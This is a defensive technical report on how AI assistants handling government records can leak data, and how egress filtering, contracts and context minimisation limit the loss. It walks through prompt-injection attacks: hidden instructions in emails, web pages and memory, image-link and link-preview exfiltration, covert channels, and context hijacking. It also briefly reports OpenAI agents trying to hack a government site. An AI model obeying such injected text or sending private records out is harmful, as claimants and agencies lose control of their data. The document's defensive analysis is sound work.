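# Egress filtering and data-loss prevention for AI systems that handle sensitive government records

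## Government records, language models and the routes by which data leaves

Government agencies keep tax returns, benefit claims, police reports and medical notes, which most people had no real choice about handing over. Officials who work with these records now use language models to summarise files, draft letters and look up rules. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The most capable ones run on specialised hardware in large data centres, and agencies commonly rent access to one over a network because running their own is expensive. When an official asks a rented model to summarise a file, most or all of the file is sent to another organisation's computer.

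Security engineers use "egress" for any transfer of data from an agency's system to a service outside its control. Most egress from a working AI system is intentional and covered by a contract the agency has signed. Exfiltration is narrower. It is the deliberate, unauthorised transfer of data out of a system by someone whose purpose is to get the data out. An official who pastes a claimant's file into a free chatbot to save half an hour has caused unauthorised egress, but this would not normally count as exfiltration because the official's purpose was to save time.

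Egress filtering restricts outbound connections and messages, mainly by destination. Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools recognise sensitive content and block, redact or report its transfer. Engineers designed both before language models existed, for traffic with a more regular structure. A DLP tool can recognise a column of dates of birth in a spreadsheet attached to an email, but it may miss a model's summary of that spreadsheet that mentions only that the claimant turned forty in March.

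### The caseworker assistant

Suppose a benefits agency gives an AI assistant to its 200 caseworkers, who each make 20 requests a day, for a total of 4,000. The agency holds 12,000 case files with 40 fields each, or 480,000 field values. In each file, 12 of the fields are identifiers such as a name, an address, a national insurance number or a bank account, which makes 144,000 identifiers across all the files. An outside company owns the model and runs it on its own servers. The assistant has three tools, for searching the case files, looking things up on the web and drafting emails.

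Suppose also, for now, that the assistant attaches one complete case file to every request. On an ordinary day the agency then sends the provider 160,000 field values, 48,000 of them identifiers. In three working days it sends as many files as it holds, though in practice active cases would be sent many times and inactive ones not at all. This breaks no rules, since the agency bought the system for this purpose. But any leak would have to be detected among that volume of legitimate traffic, and anyone who gained access to the provider's copy would obtain a great deal of data.

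### One request, from the prompt to the log

Suppose a caseworker asks an AI assistant whether a claimant still qualifies for a housing supplement after moving and, if so, whether it could draft a letter. The text the caseworker types is the prompt, and it is the first place where data can cross to an outside service. The caseworker may paste in anything, including material from another system that the assistant was never meant to handle. If the caseworker types the question into a public chatbot in another browser tab, the data leaves the agency before any of the agency's own systems can act on it.

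Next, the application searches the case database, pulls the claimant's file and perhaps adds a page of the policy manual and the claimant's last letter. The search itself may well stay inside the agency. But many retrieval systems first convert every document into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, so that the application can find passages by topic as well as by exact words. If an outside service does the conversion, the agency sends out all 12,000 files before anyone asks a question.

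The application then combines its standing instructions, the caseworker's question, the retrieved records and any earlier conversation into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one request. It sends the context to the model endpoint, the network address at which the provider accepts requests. In normal use, this is the largest crossing. A question about a change of address needs perhaps four or five fields, but the application sends the other thirty-five as well because nobody removed them. Contract terms and security rules determine which endpoints may receive which records.

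The model may reply with an answer or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as a search, a database query or a web request. The application, not the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the context. A case search stays within the agency, but a web lookup sends the query to the search company. A query about the rules for housing supplements is harmless unless it includes the claimant's name and old address. An email draft releases nothing by itself as long as a person has to press send. After each call, the application sends the enlarged context back to the model, so with the usual design a request that involves three tool calls in a row sends the claimant's file to the provider four times.

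A tool can expose data without sending it anywhere, by changing who is allowed to read it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a catalogue of security flaws that its author found in commercial AI products, describes a ChatGPT plugin through which a web page could make a user's private code repositories public. OpenAI removed the plugin.

Data can still leave after the answer appears on the caseworker's screen. If the answer contains a link to an image, the browser normally fetches the image automatically from the linked server, and the link's address can carry text from the context. Rehberger called this one of the most common security flaws in language-model applications and listed eleven affected products, including systems from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Link previews work in much the same way: when somebody pastes the answer into Slack or Teams, the chat software automatically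 contacts the linked site to generate a preview. An ordinary link sends data only when somebody clicks it. Rehberger's list dates from December 2024 and vendors have since fixed many of the individual flaws, so it is now mainly useful as a guide to the routes by which data can leave.

The last route is through logs. The application usually stores the prompt, context and answer so that someone can investigate errors later. If a hosted monitoring service stores them, there is another copy outside, and the provider may also keep its own. Some assistants also have a memory, which is text the application saves from one conversation and inserts into later ones. Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a web page or document could get into ChatGPT's memory and make the program keep sending the user's new conversations to an outside server.

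### Why untrusted text matters

Several of these exits are harmless until someone steers the model towards them, which an outsider can do with text alone. Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that a model treats as an instruction even though its user never gave it. It works because the model receives the agency's instructions, the caseworker's question and the claimant's letter as one continuous run of text, and nothing in the format reliably settles which of them has authority over the others. Anyone who can write to the benefits agency may therefore be able to get instructions into its model's context.

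Rehberger compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Developers have precise guidance for preventing SQL injection, but Rehberger wrote that prompt injection had no deterministic fix, meaning one that rules the attack out rather than making it rarer.

An attacker can steal private data through a language model if the model has access to the data, reads text the attacker wrote, and has a way to send data out. The attacker's text can then direct the model to send out the private data. If the model can't send anything out, the worst an attacker can cause is a wrong answer on a caseworker's screen, which is serious in a benefits decision but is not a leak. The caseworker assistant meets all three conditions: it has access to case files, it reads letters and web pages from outside, and it can send data out through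 web lookups and rendered links. Even if only one request in a hundred draws in a document from a stranger, that creates 40 opportunities for an attack each day.

In February 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, that could expose a user's email to an outsider. An email from outside contained instructions that led Copilot to fetch other messages from the same inbox automatically. Copilot's answer then displayed a link with the contents of those messages encoded in characters the user could not see, and clicking the link sent them out. According to Rehberger, Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, did not require a click.

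### Four sources of loss

A control that stops one kind of person from causing a loss may do nothing about another. The careless employee is the most familiar case and easily the best documented in government. Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (January 2026) described one at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for defending federal networks. Four officials told Politico that the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. None were classified, but some were marked "for official use only". The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for other staff at the time, but Gottumukkala had requested and received an exception.

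CISA's sensors did detect the uploads. The officials said they triggered several automated warnings in the first week of August alone, and that senior staff then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm. The result of that review is not public. CISA's spokeswoman replied that the acting director had permission to use ChatGPT, with departmental controls in place, and had last used it in mid-July. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the warnings came weeks after the uploads, and such a delay would itself be a problem. Either way, the sensors seem to have raised warnings without stopping the uploads. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February to ask for a list of the documents and whether anyone had tried to contact OpenAI about removing them. The second question is more important because an agency can only ask a provider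 to remove a file once it is on the provider's servers.

An Australian case involved far more people. The NSW Reconstruction Authority, which runs a housing programme in northern New South Wales, reported in *Resilient Homes Program data breach* that a temporary worker had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March 2025. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, and held personal information on 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and some health details. Investigators found no sign that anyone else had obtained the data. The agency has since added controls to block such uploads and limited manual downloads from its core systems. The download limits are arguably the better fix, because they can stop a worker from obtaining such a spreadsheet at all.

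That spreadsheet had room for about 120,000 values. The caseworker assistant attaches a full file to each request and sends its provider more than that every day. Those transfers are routine because the agency has decided who may receive the data and on what terms. The temporary worker who sent the spreadsheet through a browser bypassed that decision, which made it a breach.

In neighbouring Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. The state's information commissioner found that the department itself had failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from unauthorised disclosure (OVIC, *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, 2024).

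Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, received at least 77 reports of public employees sharing citizens' personal data with AI services between early 2024 and October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). Of these, 49 came in 2026 and 28 in the two previous years combined. The data included names, national identity numbers and health information. In one case, an after-school worker uploaded photographs of the children to make funny football pictures for the World Cup. Computerworld's *Brød retningslinjer* (2026) reported another case, in which a prison service employee entered inmates' details into ChatGPT. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the count includes only incidents that somebody noticed. B.T. noted that most of the organisations that reported breaches already had internal guidelines, and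 the authority concluded that organisational measures alone are often not enough. On 1 December, it announced a sharper focus on the problem in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026).

A malicious insider also has a valid account, but means to misuse it. *Herefordshire employee handed suspended sentence for illegally accessing personal information* (2026), published by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a case that did not involve AI. A new council employee in the children's directorate unlawfully opened about 490 records and downloaded 94 documents in four days. The council found out after staff raised concerns about access to a single referral case. An assistant with a case-search tool would make the same work quicker, because one request can summarise many files, and a log that counts only the files a person opens by hand would not record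 this access. Blocking public chatbots would not prevent this, since the insider may stay within the approved system until they copy something out.

The outsider who uses prompt injection has no account and needs only to get text into the model's context, for example by sending a letter or editing a web page that the assistant is likely to find. The leak then happens in the session of a caseworker who has done nothing wrong, and the log records it under that caseworker's name. Training staff to be careful helps very little against this. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the September 2026 disclosures about OpenAI's agents reaching US government websites. Those disclosures concern a different problem, because the agents came from outside and the agencies were their targets.

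The remaining source of loss is the provider, together with the companies that host its servers, store its logs or handle its support requests. Once the context reaches the endpoint, the agency depends on these companies' retention periods, staff and product decisions. *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reported that in July 2026, conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had shared became findable through ordinary web search. Norway's data protection authority took the view that Anthropic should have foreseen the risk. The example is imperfect because the users had chosen to share the conversations, though presumably not with the public. The agency's technical influence over such a loss ends when it sends the context, because its filters cannot recall records from a provider's servers. The surest way to reduce the damage is therefore to include less data in the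 context.

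## Deciding which records may go to which services

An agency must decide who may receive each kind of record before it can work out how much of a record to send. Agencies usually set out these decisions in a table with a row for each class of record and a column for each possible destination. The technical controls depend on this table, because a firewall can't block a destination that nobody has ruled out.

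### Classes of record

Public information, such as benefit rates and the published policy manual, can go to any service, but a question about it may still contain private details. For example, the rule on housing supplements is on the agency's website, but a caseworker who asks a service how it applies to a named woman who left her husband in March discloses her separation to that service.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires US federal agencies to protect. The National Archives keeps the list of CUI categories, which include bank supervision and the locations of archaeological sites. A federal system that holds CUI must meet at least the moderate standard for confidentiality, the middle of three levels. Most personal records the federal government holds are also CUI, and the Privacy Act of 1974 separately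 limits who an agency may disclose them to.

Tax and criminal-justice records have their own rules, which apply to whoever receives the data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives benefits agencies some income data so that they can check claims. Under its Publication 1075, those agencies must keep the data in the United States and notify the IRS before they move it to a cloud service. The FBI's security policy for criminal-justice information requires fingerprint-based background checks for people who can access the data in unencrypted form. A language model can't summarise encrypted text, so the provider's servers have to decrypt the record first, and any of the provider's staff who could read it there then need those checks.

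The classification of tax data depends on its source. A claimant's income is federal tax information if the IRS supplied it, but the same number is not if it comes from a tax return the claimant brought to an interview. Software that checks only the number cannot tell the two apart.

Classified material belongs on separate networks with their own approvals, and an ordinary office AI assistant should have no connection to them. The purchasing rules are also separate. *Part 539*, the information technology section of the US General Services Administration (GSA) acquisition manual, did not apply to national security systems in the version in force in late 2025.

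### Where the model runs

An agency that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't send the context to a provider. Only the agency's own administrators can read it, and the agency can vet and dismiss them. The drawbacks are cost and quality, since the agency has to buy and maintain the machines and is mostly limited to models whose parameters it can download. A local model can still leak information. For example, if it has a web-search tool, its queries go outside the agency just as a rented model's would.

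An authorised government cloud is a provider's service that the government has assessed for a given level of sensitivity. In the United States, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) does this once so that many agencies can reuse the result. It has traditionally graded services Low, Moderate or High, according to the harm a failure would cause. The provider's computers still process the records in readable form, but inside an authorisation boundary, the limit of the system that assessors have examined. Government versions often cost more than commercial ones and may get new models later.

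In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritising AI chat services meant for everyday use by federal staff, through a faster process called 20x that relies more on automated evidence and less on long written descriptions. An authorisation covers a particular service, not the company that sells it, and the same company may offer a consumer chatbot with the same name and much the same model. A new feature, such as a connector to an outside search engine, may also fall outside the authorisation boundary even though it appears in the same window. Each agency therefore still has to approve its own use of the service.

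A commercial API is a paid interface that businesses use to send requests to a model. The agency has a contract and can usually negotiate how long the provider keeps prompts, but without a government authorisation it has to rely on the provider's own account of its security. The agency has even less protection with a public chatbot, because the employee accepts consumer terms that allow the company to keep the conversation and, depending on the settings, use it to improve its models. The agency also has no log of what the employee entered. The CISA and New South Wales uploads both went to a public chatbot.

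Providers of commercial models mostly charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), federal agencies can get 40% off token-based use of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase. If the caseworker assistant's 4,000 daily requests use 5,000 tokens each, that is 20 million tokens a day. At a list price of $5 per million, they would cost $100 a day, or $60 after the discount, which comes to $15,000 over 250 working days. If tool calls cause the application to send each context four times, the bill rises to $60,000. A server able to run a large model can cost several hundred thousand dollars, not including electricity or staff. At $300,000, it would cost as much as five to twenty years of rented use. These prices are assumptions, but an agency of this size seems unlikely to save money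 by buying hardware. The better reason to buy it is that some records are not allowed to go anywhere else.

### The table for the caseworker assistant

This section applies US rules to the invented benefits agency as if it were American and its national insurance numbers were Social Security numbers. In the table below, "commercial API" refers only to commercial APIs without a FedRAMP authorisation.

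| Record | Agency hardware | Authorised government cloud | Commercial API | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules and rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the question contains no case details |
| Internal fraud-screening criteria (CUI) | Yes | Yes, at Moderate or above | No | No |
| Claimants' files (personal data, CUI) | Yes | Yes, at Moderate or above, after a privacy review | No | No |
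| Income data from the IRS | Yes, under IRS safeguards | Only if the service meets IRS conditions | No | No |
| Criminal history from FBI systems | Yes, for vetted staff | Only if the provider's staff meet FBI conditions | No | No |
| Classified material | No | No | No | No |

An agency could reasonably fill in some of these cells differently. A cautious agency might refuse to send fraud-screening criteria to any outside provider, since a leak would help people evade the screening. If an agency grants a person an exception, such as the one CISA's acting director received for ChatGPT, the exception should specify which records it covers.

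The assistant sends a complete case file with each request, so the most restricted field in the file determines where the whole request may go. Suppose 600 of the 12,000 files contain income data from the IRS and 120 contain criminal history from the FBI. If caseworkers ask about all files equally often, about 200 requests a day carry tax data and 40 carry criminal history. The agency could move the assistant to a service that meets the strictest rules, or run a second model on its own hardware for those requests. Leaving out the restricted fields would be cheaper, and a question about a change of address, for example, rarely needs them.

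The assistant also sends data to destinations other than the model endpoint. The embedding service, the web-search company, email recipients and the company that stores the logs each need their own entry in the table. An agency that moves its model to an authorised cloud but keeps complete prompts in an ordinary commercial monitoring service has broken the rules in its own table, probably without noticing.

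### The security controls behind the table

US federal agencies choose their security controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote it for information systems in general, so an agency has to work out how each control applies to a language model.

AC-4, information flow enforcement, is the control closest to the table. Under it, an agency sets rules for where information may travel within a system and between connected systems, and has the system enforce them. A table in a policy document sets the rules but does not enforce them, so the assistant's software must also check the class of the records and the destination before each transfer, and block any that the table forbids.

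SC-7, boundary protection, requires the agency to route outside network connections through managed points where it can monitor and control them. NIST also defines enhancements, which strengthen a control. Under SC-7(5), deny by default and allow by exception, the network refuses all traffic except what the agency has specifically approved. For the caseworker assistant, the approved destinations might be the model endpoint and one search service. SC-7(10) requires the agency to prevent exfiltration and regularly test whether data can get out. NIST includes SC-7(5) in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not SC-7(10). An agency that wants exfiltration tests has to add them itself, and it should do so for an assistant that reads strangers' letters and searches the web.

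SI-4, system monitoring, is meant to detect what the other controls did not stop. The agency must watch for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use. One enhancement, SI-4(18), covers analysing outbound traffic for covert exfiltration. CISA's sensors seem to have done part of this when they raised warnings about the ChatGPT uploads. AU-6 requires staff to review and analyse the resulting records at set intervals and report what they find.

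SC-31, covert channel analysis, is the least familiar of these controls. A covert channel passes data through features of a permitted message that were not meant to carry it. Under SC-31, an agency looks for such channels and estimates how much data each could carry. Suppose an attacker could see which of 1,000 pages on a permitted website the assistant opens. Each choice of page could convey up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. A nine-digit Social Security number takes about 30 bits, so three visits could be enough to convey one, and each visit could look ordinary on its own. NIST leaves SC-31 out of its standard sets too, perhaps because the analysis is difficult and few ordinary systems needed it in the past.

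NIST has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls adjusted for a kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The caseworker assistant fits two of these, since it answers questions like an assistant and calls tools like an agent. An overlay can help an agency choose controls, but officials must still decide whether a particular service may receive a claimant's tax data.

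### The GSA contract clause

An agency that sends a record to an outside service also depends on its contract with that service. GSA, which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government use, now has standard terms for language models in clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, meaning GSA departed from its existing regulation without waiting for formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and choose to add it to existing contracts. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into a formal rule.

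The final text of the clause is in GSA's memo RGO-2026-01. GSA's two earlier drafts, published in March and June 2026, both differ from it, and GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line account of the changes. Buyers should therefore check which version a legal summary describes.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains when the final clause applies. The government must be buying a language model, or a chatbot, agent, AI-enabled document tool or similar system in which a language model is a material feature. Government data must also go into the model or come out of it. The caseworker assistant would qualify if the agency bought it through a GSA contract. The clause does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of a model unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consultancy that analyses benefit claims for the agency might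 therefore put them through its own internal model, and the agency would have to rely on other contract terms unless its contracting officer had included that use.

**Use and access.** Companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. Otherwise, an official who clicks "agree" on a new feature could accept weaker terms for the whole agency.

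The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) that their contracts should prohibit training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. GSA's March draft followed that memo on this point, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*.

The June draft generally confined government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. It also contained detailed measures to keep the contractor's staff from reading the data during normal operations, such as encryption and audit logs that recorded activity without displaying content. Because those are draft terms, a buyer should work from the memo's wording on location and human access. The buyer can also name the permitted services and regions in its own contract, which would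 be sensible in any case because the agency's table may be stricter than a government-wide clause.

**Logging and deletion.** Under paragraph (f) of the final clause, the contractor must supply a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions, its choice of models, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. Zava (2026) noted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this duty covers only functions the system performs and records. If the assistant doesn't record the address of each web lookup, the agency may have no contractual right to a summary of those addresses. The contractor must make the summary available through a documented API with an administrative audit trail, but may use an interim method if that capability doesn't exist when the contract begins. Zava advised requesting one summary during the pilot and looking for what is missing, which seems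 an easy and useful test.

Unless the government directs otherwise, the contractor must permanently delete government data at the end of the contract, including copies, backups, embeddings and caches, and document the deletion in writing. For the caseworker assistant, this would cover the embeddings of all 12,000 case files, which a deletion certificate listing only uploaded documents would omit.

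The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, and within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less accurate. Zava pointed out that because the seven days run from identification, caseworkers may have been using the weakened version for some time before the notice arrives. The agency may suspend its use of the model at any time, but to do so it needs a way of working without the assistant.

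The final clause also defines a new term, Government Usage Context, for what the pattern of use reveals. Wiley described it as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works, or that support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Several records that are harmless individually can meet the definition together. Suppose 300 of the assistant's 4,000 requests on one day concern payslips from the same employer. Someone who saw only a count of topics, with all personal data removed, could still infer that the agency was investigating that employer.

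The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at a GSA listening session in July. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Tillipman asked whether information was tied to government use, whether it revealed how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record showed it. But a provider needs some usage data to send bills, plan capacity and detect abuse. Tillipman thought the definition helped clarify the line between protecting government information and damaging the product, but said much work remained.

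### Industry's objections and GSA's changes

Contractors objected to both drafts. The March version would have licensed the government to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", a term that GSA had dropped by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June version still drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that it was unclear when a language model was "processing" data, which would trigger the clause. The Professional Services Council (PSC), another association of contractors, asked GSA to clarify the clause's scope, narrow its provisions on the ownership of data and intellectual property, and phase in the requirements. PSC (2026) also said that the duties contractors would have to pass on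 to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, so its developer may not know that a government contractor is using it. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA made concessions on scope and subcontractors. The June draft assigned duties by role, such as developer or integrator, whereas the final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Tying obligations to data is also the better rule for preventing leaks, because a company that stores an agency's prompts poses a more immediate risk than a developer that published the model and never sees the prompts.

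Contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements on to developers of fully open models, who publish their code and data as well as their weights. Will reported that this exemption does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights. This could matter to an agency that wants a contractor to install a downloaded model on its own hardware, where the developer would receive no data.

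GSA did not meet other requests, including one for a phased timetable, and the clause took effect three weeks after the agency updated the memo. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, welcomed many improvements but told Will that parts of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, considered the final version a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data.

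### Other governments and a state deployment

Britain's Cabinet Office gave guidance similar to Government Usage Context earlier and in plainer words. In 2023 it told civil servants not to enter anything classified or sensitive, or anything that revealed the government's intentions, into public generative AI tools. Britain's classification scheme is less useful for filling in the table because its lowest tier, OFFICIAL, covers most government business. A routine circular and a claimant's medical history can both belong to that tier, so a British agency would need finer rows based on data protection law and the content of the record.

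Australia separates more of this material by tier. Its Digital Transformation Agency issued guidance in 2025 that lets federal agencies allow staff to use public AI tools with OFFICIAL information, meaning routine business, but not with information marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. This is more permissive than a blanket ban and perhaps more realistic, since staff who may use a tool for some work have less reason to hide their use of it. It depends on employees classifying information correctly as they type. The temporary worker in New South Wales, which has its own state rules, uploaded a spreadsheet containing health details, which a policy like this would not have allowed.

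Massachusetts has an AI assistant that handles residents' data. After several AI hacking incidents, Smith asked state officials how they were protecting that data (*State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*, 2026). The officials said it was safe, while advocates had concerns and lawmakers were considering new bills on privacy and AI. GSA's clause does not by itself govern what a state buys under its own contracts, so residents depend on the terms the state negotiates and the controls it operates. "Safe" could mean that the provider does not train on the data, that its staff cannot read it, or that a malicious document cannot make the assistant send it elsewhere. A contract can support the claims about training and staff access, but offers very little support for the claim about malicious documents.

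### Where the contract stops

Suppose a claimant's letter contains hidden instructions that lead the caseworker assistant to put another person's details into a web request. The provider may have honoured every term of its contract by not training on the data, keeping it in the approved region and logging the request. But whoever runs the server that receives the details has not agreed to any of those terms.

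The 72-hour notice may not help either. It applies to a material violation of the clause, and a provider could argue that the model's following instructions in a malicious letter was a security failure, not a breach of contract. The agency would then have to discover the leak from its own records, and its separate duties to report and respond to an incident would begin when it did.

The agency could have prevented this loss by blocking the connection or by keeping the other person's details out of the assistant's context. Running the model on agency hardware would not have prevented it, because the assistant could have made the same web request from inside the building.

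## Limiting what the model is given

Context minimisation means giving the model only the data the task needs. So far the caseworker assistant has sent the model all 40 fields every time, which saves its developers from working out what each task requires.

### A decision letter from five fields

Suppose a caseworker has refused a claim for a housing supplement and needs to tell the claimant by letter. The agency first states the task precisely, as "draft a letter about a refused claim" rather than "help with this case". People who know the work then list the fields that such a letter depends on, which are the benefit type, the decision, a reason code, the appeal deadline and the claimant's language. The finished letter also needs a name and address, but the model can write it without them.

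The application fetches the five values using the caseworker's access rights, so the assistant can't open a file that the caseworker can't open. The model receives something like "housing supplement, refused, reason 14 (income above limit), appeal within 28 days, Spanish". It returns a letter with blanks for the name, address and case number, which the agency's software fills in from the file. None of the 12 identifiers leaves the agency. The caseworker should start the letter from a form, because a typed request to "write to Mrs Alvarez about her refusal" would send the name anyway.

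If 1,000 of the day's 4,000 requests are letters like this, those 1,000 contain 5,000 field values instead of 40,000, and no identifiers instead of 12,000.

For other tasks, the database can compute an answer and return it instead of the field. A model that explains a pension rule may need to know whether the claimant is over 66, but it doesn't need the date of birth. With tax data, this reduces what a leak would reveal, but the same limits on where the request can be sent may still apply, because IRS rules also cover information that an agency derives from tax data. The reason code in the letter could fall under those rules if the agency refused the claim because of IRS income figures.

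Once the caseworker has finished the letter, the application should clear the conversation and any stored memory, or the next request may include the previous claimant's details. Researchers have tested this kind of carry-over very little, and *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found no existing benchmark that followed a single agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment. An agency can run its own simple test by opening two cases in a row and searching the second case's context for anything from the first.

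Sathiesh Veera, an AI architect at AT&T, described ways to limit the data an AI assistant receives in a 2026 interview with Software Engineering Radio. Engineers can give the assistant a view of a database table that omits the columns it doesn't need, or a version of an internal service that returns fewer fields. They can also check the model's database queries before running them, and question any that select every column. Veera recommended a separate data source for each business use, so that a letter-writing tool and a fraud-screening tool would not share one large store.

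Developers can also trim outgoing tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts an agent's calls and removes personal data that the tool doesn't need. Its 90 test scenarios used simulated models, so they are poor evidence of how often real agents send unnecessary personal data.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

Many early assistants searched company data through a service account, a login for software that often has very wide access. The application then had to filter out anything the user wasn't allowed to see. It is safer for the database to do this through row-level security, which checks the user's rights to each row and returns only the permitted rows.

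*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, concluded that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. In one experiment it covers, moving the check into the database cut leakage between organisations sharing a system from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. For the caseworker assistant, 0.2% would mean eight requests a day. Zero leaks in 1,000 queries is weak evidence on its own, because a system with a true leak rate of 0.3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. The better reason for confidence is that the database applies the same rule every time, whatever the model outputs.

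The software company Asana had a failure of this kind in 2025, according to Veera. It released a connector that let outside AI tools work with its customers' data, and some customers could retrieve other customers' information. The flaw affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the connector down to fix it.

The user's access rights may still be too broad if someone else will read the model's output. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes checking the permissions of everyone involved before any content reaches the model. For example, a caseworker may be allowed to see which neighbour reported a claimant for fraud, but the claimant is not. An assistant drafting a letter to that claimant should therefore never receive the neighbour's name.

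### Contextual integrity and its benchmarks

A caseworker may be allowed to read all 40 fields of a claimant's file, so access rights alone can't determine which fields belong in a request to the model. Much of the research on how to choose them starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the setting it came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may be happy to share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

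The theory of contextual integrity describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender shares it. For example, a claimant tells the benefits agency about a disability so that it can assess a claim. If the agency then sends the diagnosis to a model provider to improve the grammar of a letter, both the recipient and the purpose have changed, and it is hard to think of a norm that would allow it.

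Researchers turn this into a test by writing scenarios, marking which items a model may properly share in each, and counting what it discloses. Early benchmarks asked models to judge whether a described flow was appropriate. According to *MPCI-Bench* (2026), some took their norms from privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA. Later benchmarks had models carry out tasks, because a model may correctly judge a disclosure improper and then make it anyway.

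*CI-Work* (2026) tested workplace agents on scenarios that typically mixed four items the task needed with four sensitive ones it didn't. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Higher rates of passing on the needed information correlated with more leaks, at about 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 are now old, but *AgentCIScope* (2026) shows an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra making the same kind of mistake when a personnel officer asked it to send an update about a job candidate.

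These benchmarks often simplify the theory. *PrivacyFlow* points out that AgentDAM, a test of agents that use websites, counts any use of the sensitive data in its prompts as a leak, no matter who receives it. Government agencies have an advantage because law and policy already settle many of their norms. Caseworkers and lawyers could mark which fields are needed for each common task. With 20 tasks and 40 fields, that is 800 yes-or-no decisions, perhaps a few days' work.

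### A trusted component that chooses the data

When requests are too varied for fixed lists, software has to choose the fields. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does this with two language models. One, the minimiser, receives the user's task and personal data and selects the data the task needs. The other exchanges messages with the outside party and is given only that selection. The outsider's messages never reach the minimiser, so they can't influence the selection. If the outsider has a good reason to ask for more, the system refers the request to the user.

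The researchers tested the design on 20 invented people, each with 26 data fields, and on eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table or answering questions before a doctor's appointment. In their attack, called context hijacking, the outsider invents circumstances that make private data seem necessary. One message claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed the user's age.

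On the easier part of the test, an ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld when the outsider asked plainly, but only 45% under attack. The two-model design protected 97% under attack, but the agent supplied 87% of the information the tasks needed, down from 98%. Gemini Ultra had also produced the labels for what was appropriate to share, which probably helped its score. With GPT-4, protection under attack was 87%.

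The minimiser depended heavily on a precise description of the task, which a request like "Help with this case" does not provide. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as health or scheduling, protection fell from 97% to 69% even without an attack.

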